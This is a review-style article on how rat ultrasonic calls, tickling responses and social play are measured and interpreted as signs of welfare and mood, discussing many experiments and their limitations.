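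The calls' effects on judgement bias are less consistent. Saito and colleagues reported that rats responded to an ambiguous cue more pessimistically after hearing 22 kHz calls and more optimistically after hearing 50 kHz calls. Bierbaum, Mainzer and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing consistency and flexibility*, ran a similar experiment with 22 female rats. The rats had learned that one arm of a maze led to a sweet treat and another to a bitter one, and the researchers timed how fast the rats ran down an arm between the two. The type of call made no significant difference to their speed, or to their behavior in three standard tests of anxiety. With 11 rats per call type, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect.

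Playback shows what a call conveys to a listener, which may differ from what the caller felt. Wöhr and Schwarting's recording, for example, came from a rat exploring its cage mate's scent, and nobody knows how that rat felt. The same limit applies to *Humans correctly assign emotional valence of rat vocalizations*, in which people's judgments of the calls' valence matched the usual interpretation.

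### Affect, social signal or by-product of movement

Researchers have proposed three explanations for 50 kHz calls, and each makes different predictions:

- **Affect.** Panksepp, Burgdorf and Brudzynski hold that the calls express a good state, and Panksepp and Burgdorf suggested that they might be an archaic form of laughter. Rats should then call in any good state, with or without company, and the type of call shouldn't depend on how they are moving.
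- **Social signal.** Researchers at the University of Lethbridge in Canada suggest that the calls help rats to coordinate with each other. Calling should then depend on company, present or expected, and particular calls should accompany particular moments of an interaction.
- **By-product of movement.** Thiessen and colleagues noticed that gerbils often called as they landed on their forefeet, when the impact presumably squeezes air out of the lungs. If rat calls arise in this way, each movement should produce its own kind of call, and a motionless rat should be silent.

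Burke and colleagues in the Lethbridge group compared these explanations in juvenile male rats waiting to play. Once a day for seven days, each rat spent two minutes alone in a dark box before its former cage mate joined it. Since the rat was alone, every call was certainly its own. The researchers recorded its behavior throughout and counted how often each type of call coincided with each behavior. They then randomized the timing of the calls 10,000 times to see how much overlap chance would produce.

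The average number of calls rose from 93 on the first day to 182 on the seventh, as one would expect if the rats had learned that a playmate was coming. The time they spent moving fell from 57 to 28 seconds, which seems to contradict the idea that calls are a by-product of movement. But their movements became more vigorous, with jumps increasing from 2 to 9 per session and runs from fewer than 1 to 7. Burke and colleagues therefore concluded that the rise in calling didn't favor either affect or movement as the explanation.

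The timing of the calls was more revealing. A call accompanied the start of 96% of runs and 93% of jumps, while rats were mostly silent when resting or rearing. Trills were common when the rats walked or turned, and composite calls, which join several elements, when they jumped. The affect explanation doesn't predict any of this. Rats might switch from trills to composite calls as they grow more excited, but Burke and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation comes after the fact.

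Other details also show that rats produce these calls actively, not as a by-product of movement. Runs came with trills 30% of the time, trills containing jumps in pitch 23% of the time, and composite calls 13% of the time, although the same movement should push out the same sound. Laplagne and Costa found that calling peaks about 140 milliseconds before a movement begins, which is too early for an impact to cause it. Rats with cut laryngeal nerves move around in silence, and a trill requires the muscles of the larynx to contract rhythmically.

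Movement can still confound the use of calls to measure mood. In pooled playback data from Olszyński and colleagues, the distance a rat travelled during a 50 kHz sound had a correlation of 0.66 with the number of calls it gave. A drug that makes rats more active may therefore increase calling without improving their mood. Researchers should record movement along with sound and compare call rates during similar activity.

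The social explanation accounts for some calls that the affect explanation doesn't explain well. When cage mates are separated, both the rat that is removed and the one left in the home cage give 50 kHz calls, although Wöhr and Schwarting describe such isolation as not necessarily pleasant, or even as mildly aversive. Many of these calls are flat, and they probably serve to restore contact. Trills also seem to be partly social. In 2021, Burke, Markovina and colleagues compared juvenile rats waiting for a playmate with others waiting for food. Trills increased over days in the rats waiting for play, but no type of call increased significantly in those waiting for food. If trills simply expressed happy anticipation, they should have increased before food too, though the researchers suggest that the rats may have been too young to show the effect.

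Drugs and brain stimulation evoke 50 kHz calls in rats that are alone and have no reason to expect company, which is hard to explain in purely social terms. Burke and colleagues also acknowledge that their 2017 experiment is limited as evidence of social coordination, because the rats had no other rats to coordinate with.

The explanations are difficult to separate even when an experiment offers both social and non-social rewards. *Distinct Profiles of 50 kHz Vocalizations* let rats move between sugar water and a juvenile rat, and there was more calling during visits to the juvenile when the sugar water was sweeter. The researchers propose that the sweeter water may have put the rats in a better state or altered their breathing, or that the rats may have made shorter visits, which would raise the call rate if rats call most just after they meet. They also couldn't always tell which of the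 two rats was calling.

The affect and social explanations can both be true. Brudzynski gives the calls several social functions, such as keeping in contact and announcing a friendly approach, and argues that emotional arousal drives the calls in every case. This combined view fits the evidence best, but it is hard to test because a rat that expects company is usually also in a good state. In welfare research, a difference in 50 kHz calls between two types of housing is therefore good evidence of a difference in mood only if the rats had similar company and were similarly active.

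### Calls after mating and during fights

Male rats give long 22 kHz calls in the minutes after they ejaculate, as Barfield and Geyer reported in 1972. Male rats will work for the chance to mate, so these calls are hard to reconcile with the idea that 22 kHz calls always mean distress. The call may keep the female away while the male recovers. It may also accompany a state of withdrawal that isn't unpleasant, which would fit Burgdorf and colleagues' finding that 22 kHz calls were associated with withdrawal during mating. In a cage that houses both sexes, researchers need video to rule out recent mating before they count a 22 kHz call as a sign of distress.

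The 50 kHz calls that Takahashi and colleagues and Popik and colleagues recorded during fights pose a similar problem. A fight can be rewarding for the winner, and in the 2008 study trills and step calls accompanied appetitive behavior even during aggression. Flat calls during fights could instead mean that a rat has conflicting urges to approach and retreat. Unless researchers know which rat called and which type of call it gave, they can't tell an attacker's excitement from a defender's attempt to calm the attacker.

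### 44 kHz calls in prolonged fear conditioning

Some calls with the pitch of a 50 kHz call probably signal a very bad state. In *Male rats emit aversive 44-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations during prolonged Pavlovian fear conditioning*, Olszyński, Polowy and colleagues recorded male rats that repeatedly experienced a signal followed by a foot shock. Besides the usual 22 kHz calls, many rats gave long, flat calls that averaged about 42 kHz. The researchers defined these "44 kHz calls" as calls with a peak above 32 kHz that last more than 150 milliseconds. They checked about 140,000 calls by eye and found that this rule had misclassified only 308.

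Of 46 rats that received ten shocks, 32 gave 44 kHz calls, and all 32 also gave long 22 kHz calls. The 44 kHz calls appeared mostly in the second half of the session. They made up about 1% of calls after the first shock and 19% after the ninth, and in some rats they gradually replaced the 22 kHz calls. In control rats, which received no shocks, only four of 4,126 calls were 44 kHz calls.

The rats' behavior suggests that 44 kHz calls are aversive. The 21 rats that had suitable stretches of both kinds of calling froze 50% of the time while giving only 44 kHz calls, 40% while giving only 22 kHz calls, and 34% while silent. The difference between the two calls could be due to chance, but freezing was clearly more common during 44 kHz calls than during silence. When played to other rats, 44 kHz calls lowered heart rate, as 22 kHz calls do, but the listeners gave an intermediate number of calls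 in response.

The researchers propose that the repeated shocks increased arousal while valence stayed negative. This would fit Paul and Mendl's conclusion that pitch tracks arousal across many mammals. The 22 kHz calls also rose in pitch over the session, from 24.5 to 27.9 kHz. But Wöhr and Schwarting heard long, unusually high calls from 4 of their 31 juvenile rats, mostly during or after 50 kHz playback, and those rats had received no shocks. If these were the same type of call, excitement other than severe fear can also produce it. All the conditioned rats were male, so nobody knows how often females give 44 kHz calls during conditioning.

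A program that sorts calls only by pitch would count 44 kHz calls as signs of a good state. In three of the rats, these calls made up more than 95% of all calls in at least one interval between shocks, so the program would have rated those rats as happy then. Adding a limit on call length prevents this error.

### Call rate and sucrose preference

Call rate also differs between rats for reasons that may have little to do with their current mood. Sundarakrishnan and Clarke tested 24 male rats for 24 days, alternating sound recordings with a sucrose preference test, in which a rat chooses between plain water and weak sugar water. Researchers often interpret a low preference for sugar water as anhedonia, a loss of the ability to enjoy things. For each recording, a rat spent 20 minutes alone in a familiar box. Sundarakrishnan and Clarke recorded the same rats six more times about three months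 later.

Rats that called a lot in the first period also tended to call a lot in the second, with a correlation of 0.71. The share of trills was about as stable, at 0.76. Neither call rate (−0.13) nor the share of trills (−0.18) was clearly correlated with sucrose preference. With only 24 rats, the true correlation between call rate and sucrose preference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3.

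This result shows that the two measures aren't interchangeable, but not that calls fail to track mood. Nobody had tried to change how these rats felt, so the differences between them may reflect temperament. Sucrose preference is also a questionable standard, because people with depression don't reliably lose their taste for sugar. Calls can also continue when another response to reward weakens. In *Muscimol injection into the ventral posterolateral nucleus of the thalamus*, researchers suppressed activity in a brain region that relays touch, and male rats sought pleasant touch less but went on giving affective calls.

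Because call rates differ so much between individuals, a laboratory shouldn't conclude that a quiet rat is less happy than one that calls often. Comparing each rat's calls before and after a change in its circumstances is safer. This comparison still needs a control group, because Sundarakrishnan and Clarke's rats gave a smaller share of trills in the second period although nobody had tried to alter their mood.

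### Why silence at 22 kHz is weak evidence of well-being

Most rats make very few 22 kHz calls unless something threatens them, so a rat that makes none isn't necessarily content. In Sundarakrishnan and Clarke's first period, 85 of about 28,500 calls (0.3%) were 22 kHz calls, and in the second period 2% were. A miserable rat in a quiet cage could easily make none, because its mood can stay low without any threat to sound an alarm about.

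Rats often don't make the 22 kHz call even when something alarming happens. When Olszyński and colleagues played 22 kHz calls to their 61 rats, heart rates fell, but only three rats answered with long 22 kHz calls. In the experiments with ten foot shocks, 5 of the 46 rats never gave a long 22 kHz call. Rats that have met a predator also call more when familiar rats are present, so a rat that lives alone may be silent because no other rat is there to hear it.

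Silence is often weak evidence about a rat's mood. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of miserable rats and 2% of contented rats would give a 22 kHz call during a quiet recording. Hearing a call would then multiply the odds that the rat is miserable by five (0.10/0.02), but hearing none would lower them by only about 8% (0.90/0.98 ≈ 0.92). Silence is more informative when the researcher has reason to expect calls, for example if rats that used to call when a certain person handled them have stopped.

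### Why mouse calls don't divide in the same way

Mice have no well-established equivalent of the rat's long 22 kHz alarm call. Adult mice give ultrasonic calls mainly when they meet other mice, especially when a male courts a female, and most of these calls are above 40 kHz. A mouse in pain usually squeaks at a pitch people can hear. Researchers therefore can't divide mouse ultrasound into a low, long class for bad situations and a high, short class for good ones. They distinguish call types mostly by shape within one broad range of pitch, and the same types occur in many kinds of encounter.

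Some mouse calls seem to accompany distress. In 2016, Grimsley and colleagues described a call at about 12 kHz that mice made when restrained. This call is too low to count as ultrasound, and the filter that Abbasi and colleagues describe as typical for mouse recordings would remove it. A laboratory that records only ultrasound could therefore miss the calls most likely to indicate a bad state.

Researchers can learn something about a mouse's social interest from its calls. Wöhr and Schwarting cite findings that mice call more when they investigate a partner more, and that changing how attractive the partner is changes the number of calls. But a mouse may investigate another because it wants to mate or because it has met an intruder, and these situations may not feel the same to it. To show that a mouse call reflects valence, researchers would need to find it in several good situations and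 not in equally exciting bad ones, then test it with drugs and playback, as they have for rats.

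## Tickling as a test of positive response

Tickling makes most young rats give 50 kHz calls within seconds, so researchers don't have to wait for spontaneous calls. A person tickles a rat by hand, records its calls, and uses the number of calls to measure how much the rat enjoyed the contact. Good evidence supports this interpretation when similar rats receive the same tickling. There is much less evidence that the number reflects mood, and a higher number can even accompany a worse mood, since rats that live alone usually respond more strongly than rats with company.

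### Origins and the comparison with laughter

In 1981, the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp described how young rats at play often pinned each other on their backs for two or three seconds. He proposed counting these pins as a measure of play. About two decades later, he and Jeffrey Burgdorf began to imitate play by hand. Of the kinds of touch they compared, vigorous tickling of the whole body with four to six pins in 15 seconds evoked the most calls (Bombail, Brown and colleagues, 2021, *Crying With Laughter*). Young rats will learn a task to get tickled, and they approach a tickling hand faster than a stroking one (Cloutier, LaFollette and colleagues, 2018, *Tickling, a Technique for Inducing Positive Affect When Handling Rats*).

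Panksepp and Burgdorf (2003), in *"Laughing" rats and the evolutionary antecedents of human joy?*, gave a dozen reasons for a working hypothesis that rats' 50 kHz calls reflect a kind of positive affect related by evolution to the joyful laughter of children at play. But people often laugh when tickled even if they dislike it, and Hinchcliffe, Mendl and Robinson (2020), in *Rat 50 kHz calls reflect graded tickling-induced positive emotion*, point out that neither laughter nor a smile that reaches the eyes shows which people are enjoying it. If rat calls resembled human laughter in this respect, they would be a poor measure of enjoyment. Researchers therefore need to test whether the calls follow a rat's preferences, which they can do without settling how the calls evolved.

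### The standard protocol

Cloutier and colleagues describe a two-minute session in a box with bedding on the floor. The home cage also works if the handler first removes shelters and other objects. The session consists of four rounds of the following steps:

1. For 15 seconds, the handler keeps a hand still at one side of the box or takes it out. A rat that wants to play may nibble or lick the hand.
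2. The handler touches the back of the rat's neck with rapid finger movements for 2 to 4 seconds, avoiding the rump, which rats target in serious fights.
3. With thumb and middle finger under the forelegs, the handler turns the rat onto its back, holds it loosely and tickles its belly for 2 to 4 seconds.
4. The handler lets the rat right itself and goes back to its neck, alternating between neck and belly until 15 seconds have passed. This leaves time for 4 or 5 pins.

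A session includes 16 to 20 pins in one minute of contact. Cloutier and colleagues recommend short pins in the first session, and fewer or shorter pins if the rat stays motionless during the pauses.

Many laboratories do not follow the standard method. LaFollette, O'Haire and colleagues (2017), in *Rat tickling*, reviewed 56 experiments, in which sessions lasted from 30 seconds to 10 minutes and each rat had 1 to 46 sessions. They recommend at least five two-minute sessions. The technique can even affect the type of call. The standard method typically evokes 10 or fewer 22 kHz calls a minute, but adult rats averaged 227 in an experiment whose ten-minute sessions combined several kinds of touching and chasing.

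Tickling has no firm upper age limit. About two thirds of the experiments used rats younger than six weeks, and rats play most between about 30 and 40 days of age. Some studies found no difference in calling between rats of 24 to 44 days and rats of about 90 days, while another found that calling declined between 71 and 148 days. Adults respond best if they were also tickled when young, so researchers should compare rats of the same age and tickling history.

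The choice of control affects what a difference in calls means. Half of the 22 controlled experiments in the review compared tickling with minimal handling, which doesn't control for the person's presence, the touch or the movement. A still hand controls for the person's presence, light stroking also controls for some of the touch, and holding the rat on its back controls for restraint. Whatever the control, tickled rats made more 50 kHz calls in 15 of the 16 experiments that counted them, and in the one exception the rats had just received an injection. This consistency is reassuring, although only 7% of all the experiments in the review reported keeping investigators unaware of which treatment a rat received, and 43% didn't report assigning rats to groups at random.

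### Playful handling

Bombail and colleagues argued in 2021 that the standard tickling method relies too much on pinning. Pairs of young rats pin each other fewer than 10 times in five minutes of play, and the rat underneath has usually rolled over by choice to defend its neck, whereas a rat turned over by an experimenter has no choice. They also suggested that pinning may force rats to call, as vigorous tickling forces people to laugh.

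In their alternative, playful handling, the handler follows the rat's responses. The handler lets the rat sniff the back of the hand, then tickles its sides, back and front in turn, chases it, and changes speed and direction unpredictably. In a 30-second session, the handler touches the rat for about 24 seconds and spends the rest moving the hand toward it through the bedding, so that lively and quiet rats receive similar amounts of touch. The handler uses few pins or none.

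In an earlier experiment with this method, calls rose from an average of 83 a minute in the first session to 233 in the fifth. Bombail and colleagues contrast this with about 90 a minute in the fourth session of standard tickling in another laboratory. That laboratory used a different strain, so the comparison is weak evidence that playful handling is better. The method's flexibility also makes call rates harder to interpret, because the handler may play more energetically with a lively rat, which may call more for that reason.

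### What rats choose after tickling

Hinchcliffe and colleagues ran the affective bias test with 16 male Lister Hooded rats. In two sessions, each rat dug for food in one material just after 30 seconds of standard tickling. In two others, it found food in a different material after a control procedure. The rat then chose between the two materials. It had found food in both, so a preference for one should reflect the rat's state when it learned about that material.

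On average, the rats preferred the material they had learned about after tickling (p = 0.0003). Arousal alone is unlikely to explain the preference, because treatments that put rats in a bad state make them avoid material they learned about after them in this test.

The rats that called more during tickling also had stronger preferences, with a correlation of 0.89. A confidence interval shows how precise this estimate is. Fisher's method first converts the correlation *r* into a quantity *z* whose sampling error is roughly normal:

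*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)] = ½ ln(1.891/0.109) ≈ 1.427

The standard error of *z* is 1/√(*n* − 3), or 1/√13 ≈ 0.277 for 16 rats. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives 0.884 and 1.971, which convert back to correlations of 0.71 and 0.96. Even at the lower end, calls would account for about half of the variation in preference (0.71² ≈ 0.50), which is a lot for a behavioral measure. This correlation is the best evidence that calls during tickling are a graded measure of enjoyment, and makes it unlikely that they are mostly an involuntary response like forced laughter.

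The interval covers only chance variation among rats like these, so the correlation might not be as strong in females, in other strains or ages, or with another handler. Hinchcliffe and colleagues suggest testing whether it holds in play, mating and aggression. The correlation is also between rats, so it doesn't establish that the same rat enjoys tickling more on days when it calls more. Because the rats' responses seem to have ranged from neutral to positive, the experiment can't show whether a rat that hardly calls is indifferent to tickling or dislikes it.

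The researchers also timed how long each rat took to approach the experimenter's hand a week later. Quicker rats tended to have stronger preferences, but the correlation (−0.47) wasn't statistically significant. By the same calculation, the true value could be anywhere from −0.78 to 0.04, so approach may still be a useful measure. It would be worth testing with more rats because it needs no ultrasonic microphone.

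### Calls and optimistic choices

Rygula, Pluta and Popik (2012), in *Laughing Rats Are Optimistic*, used a judgement bias test. They taught 26 male Sprague-Dawley rats to press one lever for sugar water when they heard one tone, and another lever to avoid a foot shock when they heard a second tone. Each rat then took the test twice, once after 30 seconds of tickling and once after 30 seconds of being held the same way without tickling. The test included ten tones of intermediate pitch. Pressing the sugar lever in response to these counted as optimistic, and pressing the shock-avoidance lever as pessimistic.

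Tickling had no significant effect on the group as a whole. The researchers split the rats at the median number of calls. The 13 high callers, which averaged 60 calls during tickling, were more optimistic after tickling than after holding. They were also more optimistic after tickling than the 13 low callers, which averaged 5 calls. Tickling didn't change responses to the two familiar tones, so it hadn't just made the rats press the sugar lever more.

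Each rat took the test in both conditions, so the result can't be due to high callers always being optimistic. It fits Hinchcliffe and colleagues' finding that tickling improves the state of some rats much more than others. But it is weaker evidence than theirs, because it depends on splitting a small group in two, which treats a rat with 22 calls the same as one with 134. LaFollette and colleagues noted in 2017 that nobody had replicated the result. The training also involved foot shocks, so using this test to check a stress-free measure would still impose stress.

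### One pin, four pins or none

In their 2025 experiment in Edinburgh, Bombail and colleagues directly tested the criticism of pinning. They published their predictions and methods before collecting data. They used 128 young Wistar rats, half of them female, living in same-sex pairs. The rats first explored the arena for four five-minute periods, two with their cage mate and two alone. Over the next eight days, each rat had six 30-second sessions with either a motionless hand or playful handling that included no pins, one pin or four pins. Each group had 16 rats of each sex.

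The researchers predicted that rats given fewer pins would call more and differ less from one another. The table shows average call rates and how much calling varied. The variances come from a statistical model and are useful only for comparing groups. Repeatability is the share of the remaining variation due to consistent differences between rats, after the model accounts for treatment, sex and day.

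| Treatment | 50 kHz calls per minute | Variance between rats | Variance within rats | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motionless hand | 79 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| No pins | 147 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| One pin | 170 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Four pins | 146 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

The first prediction held only for females. They called significantly more with one pin than with four, and with four pins they didn't call significantly more than with a motionless hand. In males, all three kinds of handling increased calling by similar amounts. Bombail and colleagues conclude that females prefer less pinning, perhaps because young females tend to dodge during play while males more often roll onto their backs. This is plausible, but the experiment counted calls and didn't let the rats choose. An affective bias test comparing one pin with four would measure preference more directly.

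Because females called more than males, the researchers also suggest that females found most of the treatments, including the motionless hand, more rewarding. This is less convincing, because active rats call more, and the females switched between behaviors more often before the sessions and travelled farther in later tests. Tivey, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Sex differences in 50 kHz call subtypes emitted during tickling-induced playful behaviour*, also found that females gave more flat calls than males when they hopped, darted or approached the hand. Frequency-modulated calls around hops and darts increased with tickling in both sexes. Flat calls are a weaker sign of a good state, so a higher total in females doesn't necessarily mean that they enjoyed the session more.

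Contrary to the second prediction, differences between rats were no smaller with fewer pins, and individual rats varied more from day to day without pins than with four. Pinning therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason why some rats call much more than others.

Repeatability was about as high with a motionless hand as with tickling, so rats differ consistently in how much they call even when nobody plays with them. Rats that called a lot in the minute before a session also called a lot during it, with a correlation of at least 0.67. A rat's score therefore partly reflects how much it calls in that arena without being tickled. Measuring the increase from the minute before tickling would remove some of this effect, though rats may also call in that minute because they expect to play.

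The experiment found little sign of such expectation. Rats that had learned to expect tickling called no more in the minute beforehand than rats that had learned to expect a motionless hand. Females called more in that minute as the days passed, whichever treatment they received. The handling also had no clear effect on anxiety in two standard tests on the days after the last session. The six sessions added up to only three minutes of play, so it isn't surprising that they didn't detectably change the rats' mood.

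Some rats gave 22 kHz calls while getting used to the arena, but none did during the sessions, so these calls were too rare to analyze. It is therefore unclear whether some females found four pins unpleasant or only less enjoyable. One man did all the handling and knew how many pins each rat was due to receive, so he could have unintentionally played more energetically in some conditions. The behavioral scoring and call analysis were blind to treatment.

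### When a model of depression calls more

If calls during tickling reflect the capacity to enjoy rewards, rats with a depression-like condition should call less. Kai and colleagues tested this in the Flinders Sensitive Line, inbred rats that researchers use to model depression. These rats spend more time immobile in the forced swim test, have more REM sleep, and drink less sugar water after stress.

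The researchers tickled young males of this line and of two comparison strains every day for six weeks, starting when the rats were about three weeks old. The sessions alternated 15 seconds of contact with 15 seconds of rest, as in the standard protocol, but the handler tried to pin the rat only in the last three seconds of each bout. The handler didn't know which strain a rat belonged to. Other rats of each strain received only a light touch on the back.

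The Flinders Sensitive rats called more than both comparison strains on nearly every day the researchers analyzed. Trills made up a similar share of calls in all three strains, but the Flinders Sensitive rats gave a larger share of calls that combine a flat part with a trill. Kai and colleagues conclude that the line doesn't lack pleasure and is unusually sensitive to rewards, which may also make it vulnerable to stress. There are several ways to interpret the result:

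- **Greater sensitivity to reward.** The three strains didn't differ when the handler only touched them lightly, so the Flinders Sensitive rats don't simply call more in every situation. But the researchers had expected a depression-like response and proposed this explanation after seeing the data. If it is right, these rats should also show an unusually strong preference for a cue they learned about after tickling.
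- **The wrong model.** Earlier studies disagree about whether the line shows anhedonia without added stress. Much of its reputation rests on the forced swim test, which is a doubtful measure of despair. The calls may be measuring enjoyment correctly in rats that aren't depressed. This is compatible with greater sensitivity to reward.
- **Single housing.** All the rats lived alone, to make them more playful. Isolation alone can't explain a difference between strains that all experienced it, but the strains may react to it differently. Kai and colleagues mention that it may have been a stressor that increased calling in the Flinders Sensitive rats.
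- **A poor measure.** The calls may reflect excitability or sensitivity to touch. Shimoju (2025), in *Dorsal column pathway is involved in tactile reward-induced affective 50-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations*, cut a pathway that carries touch signals up the spinal cord, and the rats called less when stroked. A strain that feels touch more intensely could therefore call more without being in a better mood.

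The first two explanations together seem the most likely, because Hinchcliffe and colleagues' result is a good reason to trust the calls as a measure of enjoyment, but the experiment can't rule out the other two. Repeating the experiment with rats in pairs and adding an affective bias test would help, because a rat that is only more excitable or sensitive to touch shouldn't develop an unusually strong preference.

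Rats in other models of depression call less, and Kai and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found this. *Differential effects of amphetamine on ultrasonic vocalizations and locomotor activity* (Banjac, Elersič and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 male rats of the Wistar-Kyoto strain, another model of depression, with 36 ordinary Wistar rats. The Wistar-Kyoto rats gave fewer 50 kHz calls in a fresh cage and after amphetamine, morphine or a saline injection.

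The two studies are hard to compare, even though their results look opposite, because Banjac and colleagues didn't tickle their rats, which were older than Kai and colleagues' rats at the start and lived three to a cage. A weak response to amphetamine may reflect a difference in dopamine signaling without showing how much a rat enjoys play. Wistar-Kyoto rats also avoid unfamiliar rats more than other strains do, so they may simply be more inhibited in new situations. Tickling both model strains at the same age, in the same laboratory and housing, would show whether they differ in their response to play.

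### Enjoyment now and mood over time

A tickling score measures a rat's reaction to one reward at one time. That reaction may depend on the rat's mood, but it also depends on how much the rat lacks the reward. In seven of eight experiments in LaFollette and colleagues' review, rats that lived alone responded more positively to tickling than rats that lived in groups. They may enjoy it more because they have nobody to play with, much as a hungry rat works harder for food. A researcher who used tickling to compare housing conditions could therefore wrongly conclude that isolation improves mood.

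Recent stress also affects the response. Rats gave fewer 50 kHz calls when tickled one hour after restraint, but not 23 hours after it. The reduction at one hour could reflect a brief emotion that hadn't yet faded, so it isn't good evidence that tickling detects a lasting mood. Calling also reflects temperament. In five experiments in the same review, rats that consistently called a lot when tickled were less susceptible to chronic stress. How much a rat calls may therefore help predict whether it will cope badly, but it doesn't show how the rat feels now.

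Rats' responses in the first tickling sessions may reflect fear of people more than enjoyment. Hayashi, Tateishi and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin facilitates human touch-induced play behavior in rats*, tickled adolescent rats for ten days. On the first day the rats avoided the hand and rarely called. By the fifth day they had begun to call, and they called more and more until the tenth. The experimenter then tickled them in one of two rooms, and afterward they spent more time in that room.

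Hayashi and colleagues tickled a rat only after it stood up against the wall, so the rat could ask for more. Some rats stood up but then resisted being rolled over, particularly after the researchers had blocked oxytocin signaling in part of the hypothalamus. Counting requests and refusals along with calls would help distinguish an indifferent rat from one that dislikes tickling.

The handler and the setting can also change the score. Rats call more for a familiar handler. In unpublished data that Cloutier and colleagues cite, the handler's experience and vigor affected the number of calls but not the rats' preference or approach. If this result is confirmed, calls match preferences only when the tickling is the same, and comparing scores from two handlers could be misleading. Rats also call more on familiar bedding than on a bare floor, and less in bright light.

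To look for a change in mood, a laboratory could tickle all its rats in the same way until their calling levels off. In Edinburgh this took three days for males and five for females, but the rats in Kai and colleagues' study called most on day 23, so it can take much longer. The laboratory could then change the living conditions of half the rats and continue with occasional short sessions, all given by one handler who doesn't know which group each rat is in. A difference in calling between the groups that lasted for days would be reasonable evidence of a change in mood, if both groups had the same amount of company. Even then, frequent tickling could improve the rats' mood and hide part of the effect.

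## Scoring social play and reading it as a sign of welfare

Young rats also play with each other, so a researcher can measure play with a camera, without reaching into the cage. Play is fairly easy to count but harder to interpret, because hardship can increase it as well as reduce it.

### How rats play

Rats play by competing to touch the nape of each other's neck. A bout begins when one rat approaches or pounces on another and tries to rub its snout into the other's nape. The other rat can run or jump away, turn to face the attacker, or roll onto its back, which protects its nape. If it rolls over, the attacker usually stands over it in a position called a pin. The rat underneath often struggles free and goes for the attacker's nape. About 30% of play fights include such a role reversal, according to Burke's (2022) doctoral thesis on rat calls, *What Are They Good For?*

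A pin alone doesn't show that rats are playing, because adult rats also stand over an opponent in a real fight. The target of the attack is more informative. Playing rats nuzzle the nape, while rats fighting seriously bite, often at the rump. The nape is the target in around 90% of playful attacks, according to *Play partner preferences among groups of unfamiliar juvenile male rats*. Role reversals are another good sign of play, since a rat trying to win a fight doesn't give up its advantage.

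Play is harder to judge in adults than in juveniles. In one of Burke's experiments, ordinary Wistar rats aimed 3% of their attacks at the rump as juveniles and 18% as adults. Play between unfamiliar adult males can also turn into fighting, more often if one of them can't call.

### Counting attacks, defenses and pins

Observers usually score play from video, frame by frame where necessary, without knowing which treatment a rat received. They count an attack when one rat's snout touches the other's nape or is clearly heading for it, because counting only contacts would make a rat with an evasive partner seem less playful than it is.

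The observer then notes how the other rat responds. *Targeting anandamide metabolism rescues core and associated autistic-like symptoms in rats* defines play responsiveness as the probability that a rat ends up pinned when its partner pounces. Apart from the few pins that no attack precedes, the number of pins is the number of attacks multiplied by this probability. Two very different pairs can therefore have the same number of pins, as in this invented example of a ten-minute test:

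| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Nape attacks | 80 | 25 |
| Attacks by the more active rat | 70 | 13 |
| Other rat ignores the attack | 16 | 1 |
| Other rat runs or jumps away | 36 | 2 |
| Other rat turns to face the attacker | 8 | 2 |
| Other rat rolls over (pin) | 20 | 20 |
| Play responsiveness | 20/80 = 25% | 20/25 = 80% |

The two pairs have the same pin count but play differently. In pair A, one rat makes nearly all the attacks, and its partner ignores or escapes about two thirds of them. *Partner Choice and Context‐Dependent Sex Differences in Rat Rough‐and‐Tumble Play* notes that rats with little motivation to play tend to evade attacks, while rolling over seems to invite the attacker to continue. So pair A is probably an eager rat and a reluctant one. The rats in pair B start play less often, but they take turns and nearly always accept. The reluctant rat in pair A, which the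 pin count does not reveal, may be the most important finding for a welfare assessment.

Time spent in play is a broader measure, but it depends on which behaviors a laboratory includes. *The nucleus accumbens to ventral pallidum pathway regulates social play behavior* adds up time spent in nape attacks, pins and lying on the back. *Wildtype peers rescue social play and 50-kHz ultrasonic vocalization deficits* also includes chasing, wrestling and boxing. Long pins can make up most of either total. If each pin lasted one second in pair A and three seconds in pair B, pair B would spend 40 seconds longer in pins without having more of them.

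Laboratories also differ in whether they analyze individual rats or pairs. *Adverse Social Experiences in Adolescent Rats Result in Enduring Effects* counts each pin for both rats, while *Maternal Immune Activation Induced by Prenatal Lipopolysaccharide Exposure* gives each pair one score. One score per pair is statistically safer because each rat's behavior depends so much on the other's. Observers can still record each rat's attacks and defenses separately to find cases like pair A.

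Popik and colleagues showed that deep-learning software can label some social behavior in rats. To score play, a program would have to distinguish a nape attack from a sniff at the neck and keep track of which rat is which while they wrestle. Researchers should check its counts of attacks, evasions and pins separately against a person's, because it could get the number of pins right while missing most of the attacks the other rat dodged.

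### Age, partner, isolation and light

Play declines steeply after its peak at 30 to 40 days of age. Burke's Wistar rats made 52.8 nape attacks per ten minutes as juveniles but 17.5 as adults. Play will therefore decline over a study that follows rats through adolescence even if their welfare hasn't changed, so the study needs a control group of the same age.

The partner matters almost as much. Burke also tested Wistar-Kyoto rats, a strain used as a model of depression. They made 35.1 nape attacks per ten minutes as juveniles and 11.6 as adults, fewer than the Wistar rats. They didn't attack the rump more often, so irritability is an unlikely explanation. But each rat played with a partner of its own strain, so every Wistar-Kyoto rat also had a less playful partner. Burke still attributes the difference mainly to low motivation, because these rats also called, ran and jumped less while waiting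 alone for their partners. She suggests repeating the test with Wistar partners.

*Wildtype peers rescue social play and 50-kHz ultrasonic vocalization deficits* shows how much the choice of partner can change a result. Young female rats with a mutation in one copy of the gene *Cacna1c* had a play deficit, and partners without the mutation removed it. An untreated partner lets a researcher test each treated rat under the same conditions, but it may draw a reluctant rat into playing. Pairing two treated rats shows how the treatment affects play within a group, but not which rat is responsible for a change. With either design, researchers should match partners for sex and weight.

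Most laboratories isolate rats before the test to make them play more. The isolation period ranges from ten minutes in *Behavioral Phenotyping of Juvenile Long-Evans and Sprague-Dawley Rats* to 24 hours in the nucleus accumbens study. *Evaluation of the Effects of Enlarged Housing on Social Play* used 2.5 hours, which raises the motivation to play to about half its maximum, so the score can still rise or fall. *Maternal Immune Activation* makes the same claim for 3.5 hours, so the period needed probably depends on the laboratory.

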